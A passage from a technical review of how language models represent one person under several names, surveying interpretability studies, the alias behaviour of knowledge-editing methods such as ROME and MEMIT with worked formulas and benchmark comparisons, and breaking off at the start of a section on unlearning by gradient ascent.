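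The mechanism at the early site seems to vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek lines. GPT and LLaMA models matched the original account. In Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring early attention mattered more than restoring early feed-forward contributions, and the effect was concentrated in the fourth layer. In a second test, however, severing those attention layers barely reduced the effect. The researchers concluded that severing doesn't suppress attention properly, and a third test, which set the contributions to zero, supported the first. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is a version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek's larger model, so the exception may be a single family. Each test also used only 100 facts.

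If attention does more of the recall in some models, the choice of name may matter more in those models, though nobody has tested this. Attention gathers the pieces of a long name, and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" has different pieces from "Pelé".

Recall also uses several mechanisms. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises recent work in which their contributions add up to the answer. Geva and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and others (2023) in which editing layers other than those identified by causal tracing successfully changed facts. Finding where a fact matters during recall therefore does not show that it is stored only there.

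The network's representation of a person also depends on the words around the name. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should be completed with Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020 should be completed with Juventus. In four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they took the hidden state at the last token of a name from a prompt about one year and inserted it into the prompt about the other. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's answer, and hardly changed the scores of answers for other years. A general shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the person.

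The same hidden state can therefore lead to different facts about Ronaldo, depending on what came before his name. Niwa and colleagues also found a direct route, in which the last token of the prompt reads the year directly from the middle layers onward, without going through the name. Both routes contributed in most of the prompts. The study tested only years, but other context could plausibly work similarly. "The footballer Edson Arantes do Nascimento" may lead the model to recall more than the name alone does, and part of the answer may come from "footballer" alone.

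### Whether mentions of one entity end up close together

None of these studies gave an entity a second name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues did so in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), using 164,516 English sentences that mention 7,877 entities under 24,289 names. They tested whether hidden states for the same entity lie close together and apart from those for other entities. The models were GPT-2, Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion weights), Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

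A left-to-right model reaches a name before it has read the rest of the sentence, so the researchers gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the hidden state at the name's last token in the second copy. They then reduced each hidden state to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find directions in which mentions of the same entity lie close together relative to the distance between entities.

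The scoring works as follows. For each entity e, compute the average of all its mentions, then assign every mention in the data to the nearest average. Class(e) is the set of mentions that really refer to e, and Cluster(e) is the set of mentions assigned to e's average. Then:

purity(e) = |Cluster(e) ∩ Class(ê)| / |Cluster(e)|

inverse purity(e) = |Cluster(e) ∩ Class(e)| / |Class(e)|

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

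where ê is the entity with the most mentions in the cluster. Suppose the data contains ten mentions of Pelé, and six of them are nearest to his average. Two mentions of another Brazilian footballer, Garrincha, are nearest to it as well. Purity is 6/8, or 0.75, because two of the eight mentions in the cluster belong to someone else. Inverse purity is 6/10, because four of Pelé's mentions ended up elsewhere. F1 is 0.67.

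Sakata and colleagues also measured how much an entity's names vary. For each pair of names, they divided the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer name, and they averaged this over all pairs. "Pelé" and "Pele" differ by 0.25 on this measure, while "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" differ by 0.96. Plotting F1 against variability gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well a layer copes with varied names. These are the areas for selected layers:

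| Model | Layer 0 (embeddings) | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.377 | 0.574 | 0.644 | 0.658 | – | – | 0.663 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.290 | 0.473 | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.761 | 0.635 | 0.818 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.290 | 0.506 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.441 | 0.737 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.787 | 0.665 | 0.833 |
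| Mistral 7B | 0.305 | 0.693 | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.764 | 0.662 | 0.826 |

GPT-2, which has only 12 layers, scores at best 0.66, barely above the 0.61 of FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. The four larger models reach just over 0.8. Llama-2 7B's score peaks around layers 5 to 8 of 32 and then declines steadily. The researchers suggest that in the later layers, preparing to predict the next word interferes with telling entities apart.

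The models did better on the reverse problem, where several entities share one name, with best scores ranging from 0.8 to 0.9. In the embeddings of Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together, but by layer 8 they form separate groups.

All five models did notably worse when an entity's names had little in common (variability above 0.8), a drop the average doesn't show. Sakata and colleagues give the example of the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, for which Llama-2 7B scored an F1 of 0.5. An entity known only as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" would also have variability above 0.8. Birth names, stage names and nicknames tend to differ this much, and those are the aliases that matter most for unlearning.

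### What the clusters do and do not establish

The scores are evidence that the hidden states contain information about identity, but weaker evidence that a bare alias leads to the same state as the canonical name.

One reason is that the second copy of each sentence lets the model use all the context in the first. A sentence about Taugrés winning a basketball game in Spain identifies the team fairly well even if the model doesn't recognize the name. Two names could therefore end up close together because their sentences cover similar subjects. By contrast, in "Edson Arantes do Nascimento was born in", the model has only the name to identify the person.

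Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions that group the mentions correctly, so a good score in the 20-dimensional projection shows that such directions exist, but not that they dominate the full 4,096-dimensional hidden state. The FastText vectors went through the same procedure, so they are a fair comparison. But the researchers generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions, without this fitting, so the near-zero score of those vectors doesn't show how much the fitting alone can raise a result.

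Skipping the projection would not resolve the question, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions scored 0.99, higher than any of the models. Each mention is included in its own entity's average, and some entities have only five mentions, so in a space that large every mention tends to be closest to that average.

In one of two further experiments on whether the grouping affects what a model does, Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2 7B complete prompts such as "[X] was founded in" for 20 organisations whose names varied little and 20 whose names varied a lot. On average, an organisation's most common answer made up 71 per cent of its completions in the first group and 39 per cent in the second. The model gave 1934 as the founding year of the "Red Crescent Society" and 1919 for "Red Crescent". These results fit the idea that scattered hidden states lead to inconsistent answers, but names that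 look very different may also be rarer, which would also make the answers less consistent.

The other experiment took a mention's hidden state from Llama-2 13B and inserted it in place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" The wrong option was always a close neighbour, such as San Francisco for San Diego. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so it can make some use of the identity in a hidden state. But the correlation between an entity's F1 score and its accuracy here was only 0.18, and choosing between two candidates is easier than recalling a birthplace.

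### Single neurons for single entities

A more direct test is to intervene on one part of the network while the model recalls a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single feed-forward neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. Each neuron is one entry in the lookup table. It detects a pattern in the incoming vector and adds a corresponding output. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that the brain might have a single cell that represents one's grandmother.

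They used short prompts with almost no context, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. The score favours neurons that respond both strongly and steadily:

S = (average activity)² / (standard deviation of activity)

with activity measured relative to the neuron's normal level. For 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 per cent of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

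Multiplying the activity of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall score for facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similar effect. Switching on a neuron could also make the model recall facts about an entity without seeing its name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity's hidden state and switched on the neuron for the right entity. Among 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer appeared in its top five next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when they used a different entity's neuron.

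Both tests used settings that somewhat favored a strong result. Multiplying by −3 makes a neuron push the hidden state in the opposite direction, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. In the reverse test, Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity, up to 200 times the normal setting. Even so, a neuron that controls access to many facts about a person would be a likely place for that person's aliases to converge. The top neuron was the same for most spelling variants of "Barack Obama", for the FBI's abbreviation and full name, and for Paris in several scripts.

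Outside the Qwen family, the evidence is much weaker. In Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, only 5 of the 40 neurons that passed the first test also passed the second. In the four models from other families, variants of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Qwen is also the family where Choe and colleagues found that early attention matters more than feed-forward layers. Both findings can be true if early attention assembles the name and the neuron then responds to the result, but they come from different methods and models of different sizes.

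Some of the neurons in Yona and colleagues' list may respond to a word at least as much as to an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair the two names end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the last token. Mexico and New Mexico, however, have different neurons. The researchers also tested only easy name variants, none as different as a birth name is from a stage name.

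### Features that respond across languages and images

A network has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons in a layer, so many concepts are probably spread across several neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to break a hidden state x down into separate parts:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each d is a direction, each f is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises active directions, so only a few have an f above zero for any token. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one stands for from the text that activates it.

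In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features correspond to people such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin. According to Anthropic's summary, these features respond to an entity's name or description in many languages.

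This is the best evidence that something in a large model stands for an entity independently of its spelling, because a feature that is active for both an English name and a Japanese description does not depend on shared tokens. The result may not hold for less famous entities, however. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger autoencoders before they had a feature of their own. The bridge is very famous, but a minor singer's birth name and stage name may share no feature that anyone could find.

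A feature can also be less specific than its label suggests. Templeton and colleagues report that the bridge feature also responds, more weakly, to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader objects that most of the feature's activity has nothing to do with the bridge. Both the label and the objection can be right, since the feature's strong responses are specific to the bridge and its weak ones are far more common. Removing the feature would also affect how the model handles those other places. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it reflects the model's actual computations.

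Other features respond mainly to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found such features in Google's Gemma 2 2B by comparing translations of the same sentences in ten languages. A hidden state for "Пеле" could therefore include the same entity feature as the one for "Pelé", along with features for Russian.

### The wording never quite disappears

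If later layers kept only the meaning of a text, the difference between two names for the same person would fade with depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) tested this by comparing an original text with a paraphrase that has the same meaning and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. In one of the two datasets, the distractor is mostly the same sentence with a different entity. A layer that fails there would, for example, place a sentence about Pelé closer to the same sentence about somebody else than to a rewording about Pelé.

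Such failures occurred at every depth in the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, though less often in the later layers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helped only in the upper half of the network. Models trained to compare meanings were nearly perfect on the dataset with changed entities but failed on a harder one that changed attributes and relations.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover the original token from its hidden state. The classifiers did very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better again later. The middle layers were no better at representing meaning, and on several tasks they were worse. So a model does not steadily replace information about spelling with information about meaning from layer to layer. These tests compared whole sentences rather than two names for one person, but they make it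 unlikely that the hidden states for "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" ever become identical.

They don't need to be identical to share a fact. As a simplified picture, write the two hidden states as

h(Pelé) = s + u₁ and h(Edson) = s + u₂

where s is what they have in common and u₁ and u₂ reflect the particular names. If the three parts are of equal length and at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity of the two states is 0.5, which is far from identical. A feed-forward neuron multiplies its incoming vector by a set of weights w, so it responds to "Pelé" with w·s + w·u₁. If w lines up with s, the neuron responds equally to both names, and anything it adds is available under both. If w lines up with u₁, it responds only to "Pelé". Both kinds of neuron can exist in the same layer, and a change in the weights could affect either.

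This is also why the clusters and the wording effects don't conflict. Sakata and colleagues looked for the directions that make up s and found them. Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between whole vectors, which also include u₁ and u₂.

### Where two names could meet and where they could part

"Pelé" and his birth name start with different tokens, and the model has to build the birth name from parts that also appear in other people's names. If it has rarely seen the full birth name, the last token may gather general attributes of Portuguese names, which are enough to produce "Brazil" without identifying anyone. Changing how the model processes "Pelé" at this stage probably won't affect how it processes the birth name.

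Two names for the same person are most likely to activate the same neurons in the early and middle feed-forward layers. If they do, changing what those neurons add under one name will also affect the other. The size of the effect depends on how much of the key the names share, which probably varies from person to person. The overlap should be greater for famous people, since every clear case of a shared neuron or feature involves a very well-known entity, and there will be none if the model has never connected the names.

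The upper attention layers are mostly shared by all names, because the same heads extract birthplaces for thousands of people. Changing how a head reads a birthplace could remove the fact under both names, but it could also damage the answers about everyone else. The exception is a head that links the token "Pelé" directly to "Brazil", a link that works for only one name. When a prompt contains other clues, such as a year or a profession, part of the answer can reach the end of the prompt without going through the name, so a change at the last name token would miss that part under every alias.

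## Changing a fact under one name and asking under another

Several groups have tested whether an edit made under one name, such as changing Pelé's country of birth to Portugal, also takes effect under another. Their results range from almost no carry-over to perfect carry-over. For ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a widely used method, a short calculation shows how much of the change carries over to any other name.

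### How ROME writes a new fact

Inside a feed-forward network, a first matrix turns the hidden state into a much longer vector, and a nonlinear function transforms that vector. A second matrix, W, turns the result into the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. In ROME, the key k is the input to W and the value v is its output, so v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that holds many key-value pairs. An edit has to insert one new pair while disturbing the others as little as possible.

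The engineer first chooses a layer. Causal tracing points to the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of them could store any fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used layer 17 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of 32 in Llama-2 7B.

ROME then computes k\*, the key for the name. It runs the model on short texts that end with the name and reads the key at the name's last token. Because the preceding words alter this key, ROME averages over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens each, which the model writes itself:

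k\* = (1/N) Σ k(x_j + s)

Here s is the name, x_j is the j-th opening, N is the number of openings and k(·) is the key at the last token.

The next step finds v\*, the value that would make the model give the new answer. The weights stay fixed while an optimiser searches for the vector z that minimises

L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z[o\* | x_j + p] + KL(P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′])

P_z gives the model's probabilities when z replaces the layer's output at the last token of the name, and P gives its normal probabilities. In the Pelé example, p is the prompt "Pelé was born in" and o\* is the new answer, "Portugal". The first term falls as "Portugal" becomes more probable. The second penalises any change in how the model completes the prompt p′, "Pelé is a", using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

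Finally, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the layer's keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among those keys. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, as the edit requires. Of all the matrices that do this, W′ changes the layer's outputs for the sampled keys the least, measured by squared error.

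Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8 per cent of the original questions and 88.1 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 99.6 and 82.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But most paraphrases in such tests reword the relation and keep the subject's name, as Yao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), so these scores are little evidence of how the model answers when the subject is called by an alias.

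### What an alias receives

Suppose the engineer now asks about Edson. At the edited layer, the last token of the birth name produces its own key, k′. Multiplying the new matrix by this key gives

W′k′ = Wk′ + r(v\* − Wk\*), where r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The alias therefore receives the same change as the canonical name, multiplied by a single number, r. The alias gets the whole change if r is 1 and none of it if r is 0. A negative r pushes the output the opposite way.

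An invented example with two-number keys shows the role of C. Let

C = diag(4, 1), k\* = (1, 1), k′ = (1, 0).

C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so the first entry tends to be much larger than the second in ordinary text. C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1). The dot product of C⁻¹k\* with k′ is 0.25 and with k\* is 1.25, so r = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Without C, r would be 1/2.

Let W = (2, 0), so that the layer outputs 2 for both names, and let the edit require an output of 7 for k\*. The formula gives W′ = (3, 4). The output for the canonical name k\* rises by 5, to 3 + 4 = 7, while the output for the alias k′ rises by 1, to 3.

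The two keys share only their first entry, which is common among all keys. C⁻¹ discounts common features, so a shared feature such as "this is the end of a person's name" adds little to r. If the alias had shared the rarer entry instead, with k′ = (0, 1), r would be 0.8. An edit carries over to an alias mainly through the features that distinguish the person from everyone else.

The result also depends on which name the engineer edits. If the engineer edits at (1, 0) and the question uses (1, 1), r is 1 and the whole change carries over. An edit at a key with only common features spreads to every key with those features, including those of unrelated people.

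Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2), a step called whitening, puts common and rare directions on the same scale. The numerator of r is the dot product of the two whitened keys. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a similar coefficient for the interference between separate facts. An edit leaves another fact unchanged only if the two whitened keys are at right angles. An engineer wants r to be large for the same person's aliases and zero for everyone else, but the formula does not identify which keys belong to the same person.

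MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert many facts at once. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes MEMIT as spreading the change over several layers and solving a least-squares problem for the keys and values. In GPT-J, Yao and colleagues used layers 3 to 8. For a single edit, an alias receives roughly the fraction r of the change at each layer, calculated from that layer's own keys and C. Two names that are far apart at one layer may be closer at another.

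### Why r does not settle the answer

An alias with r = 0.2 might switch fully to the new answer or keep the old one. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such edits as additions that counter the old knowledge without removing it. The answer under the alias then depends on whether the addition outweighs the old knowledge.

Suppose that under the alias, "Brazil" leads "Portugal" by 3 points in the scores the model converts to probabilities, and that the full edit would shift the difference by 20 points toward "Portugal". If the effect shrinks in proportion to r, then at r = 0.2 the shift under the alias is 4 points and the answer flips. If the full edit shifted the difference by only 10 points, the shift under the alias would be 2 points and the model would still answer "Brazil", though less confidently. A stronger edit therefore flips more aliases at the same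 r, but it can also flip answers about other people whose keys overlap with k\*. Yan and colleagues found that ROME edits in Llama-2 7B made the value vectors much longer.

The proportional effect is a simplification, because the layers above the edited one are nonlinear. Cao and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed to the new answer before and after an edit. In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers supplied most of the increase, even though ROME and MEMIT rewrite only feed-forward weights in lower layers. Those attention heads read a different hidden state for the alias, so the same added vector may have a larger or smaller effect. The old answer can also reach the end of the prompt by routes that bypass the edited layer.

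### How far apart the keys are

Yan and colleagues measured the overlap for 100 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits. They asked GPT-4o-mini for ten other ways of naming each subject and compared the keys for these names with the original's at layer 5 of Llama-2. They divided each similarity by the original name's similarity to itself, which makes the measure essentially r. It generally fell from 1.0 for the original name to below 0.4 for the rephrased names, and in some cases to the level of random keys. In a plot of the keys for "Slovenia", some rephrasings lay close to the original and others far away, so a single figure for a person would hide large differences between their aliases.

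They then edited 400 facts one at a time and tested them under the new names. With Llama-2 7B on CounterFact, ROME's edits worked every time under the original name and about 62 per cent of the time under the others. MEMIT's worked 99 and 73 per cent of the time, respectively. Most aliases switched to the new answer even though r was generally below 0.4, which would be expected if the edits are much stronger than the original name requires. On zsRE, the rates under other names were lower, at 44 per cent for ROME and 54 per cent for MEMIT.

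ROME succeeded only 13 to 14 per cent of the time when the subject's tokens were shuffled, so sharing tokens with the original name does not guarantee a similar key. The edit still worked 90 per cent of the time when the name was kept and 512 tokens of unrelated text were added.

Some unrelated keys were very close. In a search through 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text, the unrelated passage with the key closest to Michael Jordan's was about career assists and ended with "Kobe". Kobe Bryant and Jordan have much in common, but editing a fact about one should not change facts about the other.

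The repair that Yan and colleagues propose, called Robust Edit Pathway (REP), moves the keys. It inserts a small trained network, an adapter, between the key and W:

k̂ = k + g(k) f(k)

The function f computes a shift, and g determines for each token whether to apply it. Training pulls the keys of the other names towards k\*, using the same whitened similarity, while holding k\* in place. For each subject, the researchers trained the adapter on five of the ten names and kept the other five for testing.

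Adding REP to ROME on Llama-2 7B raised success from 61 to 88 per cent on the names used in training and from 63 to 76 per cent on held-out names, so having a list of aliases to train on still helps a good deal. Locality, the share of related but different facts that the edit leaves intact, fell only from 96.1 to 94.6 per cent. It fell much more with MEMIT on Qwen2-7B, from 90.3 to 81.8 per cent, while held-out success rose from 75 to 90 per cent. REP also needs extra training for each edit, and the researchers tested it only on single facts.

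### Results from the alias benchmarks

In the first large test of aliases, changes made under one name usually carried over to others. For their benchmark RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues took each subject's aliases from Wikidata and put them into the same question template as the original name. The benchmark covers 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 invented changes, half about randomly chosen entities and half about popular ones. An answer counted as correct if the new object appeared, under any accepted name, within 20 tokens. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate weight changes, on models with between 1.5 billion and 20 billion weights. Accuracy on their alias test, Subject Aliasing, was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting.

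Edits carried over to a different name much better than to their other consequences. For example, an edit that changes someone's mother should also change their siblings. On this kind of logical consequence, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 per cent for random entities and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

Yao and colleagues reached a very different conclusion using a test called Subject Replace, which substitutes an alias or synonym for the subject of an edited zsRE question. They took the alias from Wikidata where they could and otherwise asked GPT-4 for a synonym. "PRDM16", a gene, became "PR domain containing 16", and "table tennis" became "ping pang". On 293 such questions, GPT-J scored 37.4 per cent after ROME edits and 27.7 after MEMIT edits, compared with 94.9 and 87.2 on ordinary paraphrases from the same dataset. Both methods scored only a little better on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. They conclude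 that these methods adapt to one expression for the subject and fail to generalise to the subject itself.

SERAC did even worse, at 17.8 per cent. It leaves the original weights unchanged, stores each edit in a separate memory, and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns a stored edit. If the classifier does not match "ping pang" to an edit about table tennis, the original model answers as before. An external filter can therefore have the same alias problem as an edit to the weights.

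The two benchmarks' results probably differ largely because they count different questions. Cohen and colleagues exclude failed edits and any question the model got wrong before the edit, which left only 33 per cent of the questions in the random subset for GPT-2 XL. Yao and colleagues chose aliases without requiring that the model recognise them. Excluding failed edits matters less here, since ROME's success rate on zsRE with GPT-J was 99 per cent.

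That requirement matters a lot in other tests. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied the original RippleEdits protocol to 100 edits about popular entities. MEMIT scored 1.00 on Subject Aliasing for both LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, but 44 per cent of the LLaMA-3 edits had worked under the original name, compared with 99 per cent for Qwen2.5. If the failed edits also counted as alias failures, the LLaMA-3 score would be about 0.44. The high scores may also leave little room for methods to differ. *MetaKE* (2026) reports a new editing method that, with LLaMA-3 8B, beat AlphaEdit, a more constrained relative of MEMIT, on the other five RippleEdits criteria but only matched it on aliases.

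Cao and colleagues reported lower figures in 2026, using 120 edits from the popular part of RippleEdits. They chose edits that came with multi-hop tests, so the sample is not typical of the benchmark. Their ROME and MEMIT results varied widely between GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B:

| Method | Cohen and colleagues, all settings | Yao and colleagues, GPT-J | Yan and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Cao and colleagues, Llama-2 7B |
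|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | at least 87 | 37 | 61–63 | 53 | 73 |
| MEMIT | at least 87 | 28 | 73 | 22 | 79 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 73 | – | 25 | 24 |
| New fact in the prompt | at least 87 | 89 | – | 1 | 5 |

All figures are percentages of alias questions that got the new answer, but some of the gap between the last two columns and the others may come from the scoring. Cao and colleagues also tested methods that alter hidden states while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. In one such setting on GPT-2 XL, none of the edits worked under the original name, yet the alias score was 0.94. That score can't reflect an edit carrying over, so something other than carryover must also raise it.

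UniEdit, a benchmark by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), covers a much wider range of entities, with 311,000 entries built from Wikidata across 25 fields. It tests aliases alone and together with other complications, such as reversed relations, multi-hop questions and aliases for the answer. Most methods scored lower when a question combined an alias with several of these. The generality score covers all the questions whose answers should change after an edit. On this measure, GPT-J scored 33.0 per cent before editing, 45.3 after ROME edits and 43.9 after AlphaEdit edits. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.8 before editing and 51.4 after ROME edits.

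The unedited scores are this high partly because UniEdit inserts true facts, some of which the models already know. A correct answer under an alias may therefore reflect what the model knew before the edit, which makes UniEdit weaker evidence about aliases than inserting false facts would be. The generality score also mixes aliases with every other complication. Still, it suggests that ROME's changes help little on questions far from the edited wording.

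### Fine-tuning and stating the fact in the prompt

Fine-tuning changes weights by ordinary training on the new fact, without computing a key for the name. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 73.0 per cent of the replaced names, about twice ROME's score. T-Patcher, which adds a few trained neurons to the last layer, scored 96.7 per cent.

These scores look less impressive next to the damage to other answers. On CounterFact, Yao and colleagues asked the edited models about neighbouring subjects whose answers should have stayed the same. GPT-J kept its previous answer 1.0 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 8.4 per cent after T-Patcher, 93.6 after ROME and 97.2 after MEMIT. A model that gives the new answer about almost anyone will also give it under an alias, without connecting the two names. The alias test used zsRE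 questions instead of CounterFact. On zsRE, T-Patcher preserved 96.2 per cent of unrelated answers, but this was a much easier check because the questions had nothing to do with the edited subject.

Fine-tuning also did better on the replaced names than on the original zsRE questions, where it succeeded only 54.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that the two sets differ in difficulty. In UniEdit, by contrast, fine-tuned models kept about 90 per cent of their unrelated answers. How far fine-tuning spreads a change evidently depends on how the model is trained and tested.

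An engineer can also state the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues began their prompts with "Imagine that" and the new fact before asking the question. GPT-3 then gave the new answer to every alias question that passed the filter, in all three subsets. Yao and colleagues tested IKE, a method that also adds worked examples of when to use a new fact and when to ignore it. With GPT-J, it scored 88.8 per cent on the replaced names.

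When a prompt states a fact about "table tennis" and then asks about "ping pang", the model can use anything it has learned about the two names to link them, so their keys no longer need to overlap at one edited layer. But it can also copy the answer from the prompt. IKE preserved only 35.6 per cent of GPT-J's answers about neighbouring subjects on CounterFact, so some of its alias score probably comes from copying.

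Cao and colleagues found that changes made with IKE almost never carried over to other names. The rate was 1 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 5 per cent for Llama-2 7B, although IKE worked on 96 and 93 per cent of the original questions. Their version used 16 worked examples and Yao and colleagues' used 32, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap in results. The problems with their alias score may also apply here. IKE doesn't remove the old fact, which stays in the weights, and the new fact works only while it is in the prompt.

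### What the tests leave out

None of these benchmarks reports results by type of alias. Some aliases are longer or shorter versions of the same name, as with "Prince Roger Nelson", which contains "Prince", and "Republic of Slovenia", which ends with "Slovenia". Yan and colleagues give the Slovenia alias as an example on which edits often fail, although ROME might be expected to handle it well, because it averages k\* over different openings before the name and "Republic of" is in effect one more opening. A stage name and a birth name with no word in common are probably harder still, but an average over both types of alias can't show how much harder.

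Descriptions are a more extreme case. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested AlphaEdit with two-hop questions on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.58 when the edit changed the first fact in the chain, whose subject the question named. It was between 0.02 and 0.12 when the edit changed the second fact, whose subject the model had to work out from the first. The edited layer may never receive a key close to the k\* in the ROME formula, because the model identifies the subject only in later layers. The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, scored between 0.73 and 0.94 on the second kind of question, so the failure is not inherent in changing weights.

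The tests also all edit the fact under the standard name and ask about it under the alias. Since r is not symmetric, editing under the alias and asking under the standard name could give quite different results. The choice of name to edit may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

Most of the scores record whether the new answer appears and treat every other response as the same kind of failure. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed questions for each of three models after ROME edits, drawn from all their kinds of test, not only aliases. The models still gave the old answer in 20.5 to 27 per cent of these failures. In the rest, they gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or replied with something like "unknown". All of these responses are failures if the goal is to correct a fact, but only the old answer is a failure if the goal is to remove it. An alias score that counts new answers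 doesn't show how often the old answer still appears.

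## Unlearning a person and asking under another name

ROME computes one key from one name, so a short formula gives the share of an edit that reaches an alias. Most unlearning methods compute no key and instead train the model further on a forget set, which can change any weight in the network. How much of the change reaches an alias then depends on which texts are in the forget set and how much the two names rely on the same weights.

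For a single small training step, there is a counterpart to r. Let x be a question from the forget set, such as "Where was Pelé born?", let x′ be the same question about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, and let y be the answer. The gradient g(x) lists, for every weight, how fast log p(y | x) rises as that weight increases. A step of size η that makes the answer less probable under "Pelé" subtracts η g(x) from the weights, so that

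change in log p(y | x) ≈ −η g(x)·g(x)

change in log p(y | x′) ≈ −η g(x)·g(x′)

The change for the alias question, as a fraction of the change for the original question, is therefore (g(x)·g(x′)) / (g(x)·g(x)). The two questions share most of their words and the answer, and the same attention heads probably extract the birthplace for both, so the fraction can be well above zero even if the model has not learned that the names refer to the same person. But the same is true for a question about Garrincha, who was also born in Brazil. The gradients change over the many steps of a real unlearning run, so the formula is only a rough guide to which prompts a method will affect.

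### What each method trains on

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to minimise

L_GA = E_F[log p(y | x)]

where E_F is the average over the forget set. A log-probability has no lower limit, so if the training goes on too long, the model ends up producing gibberish. Such a model fails under every alias too, but only because it fails at everything.

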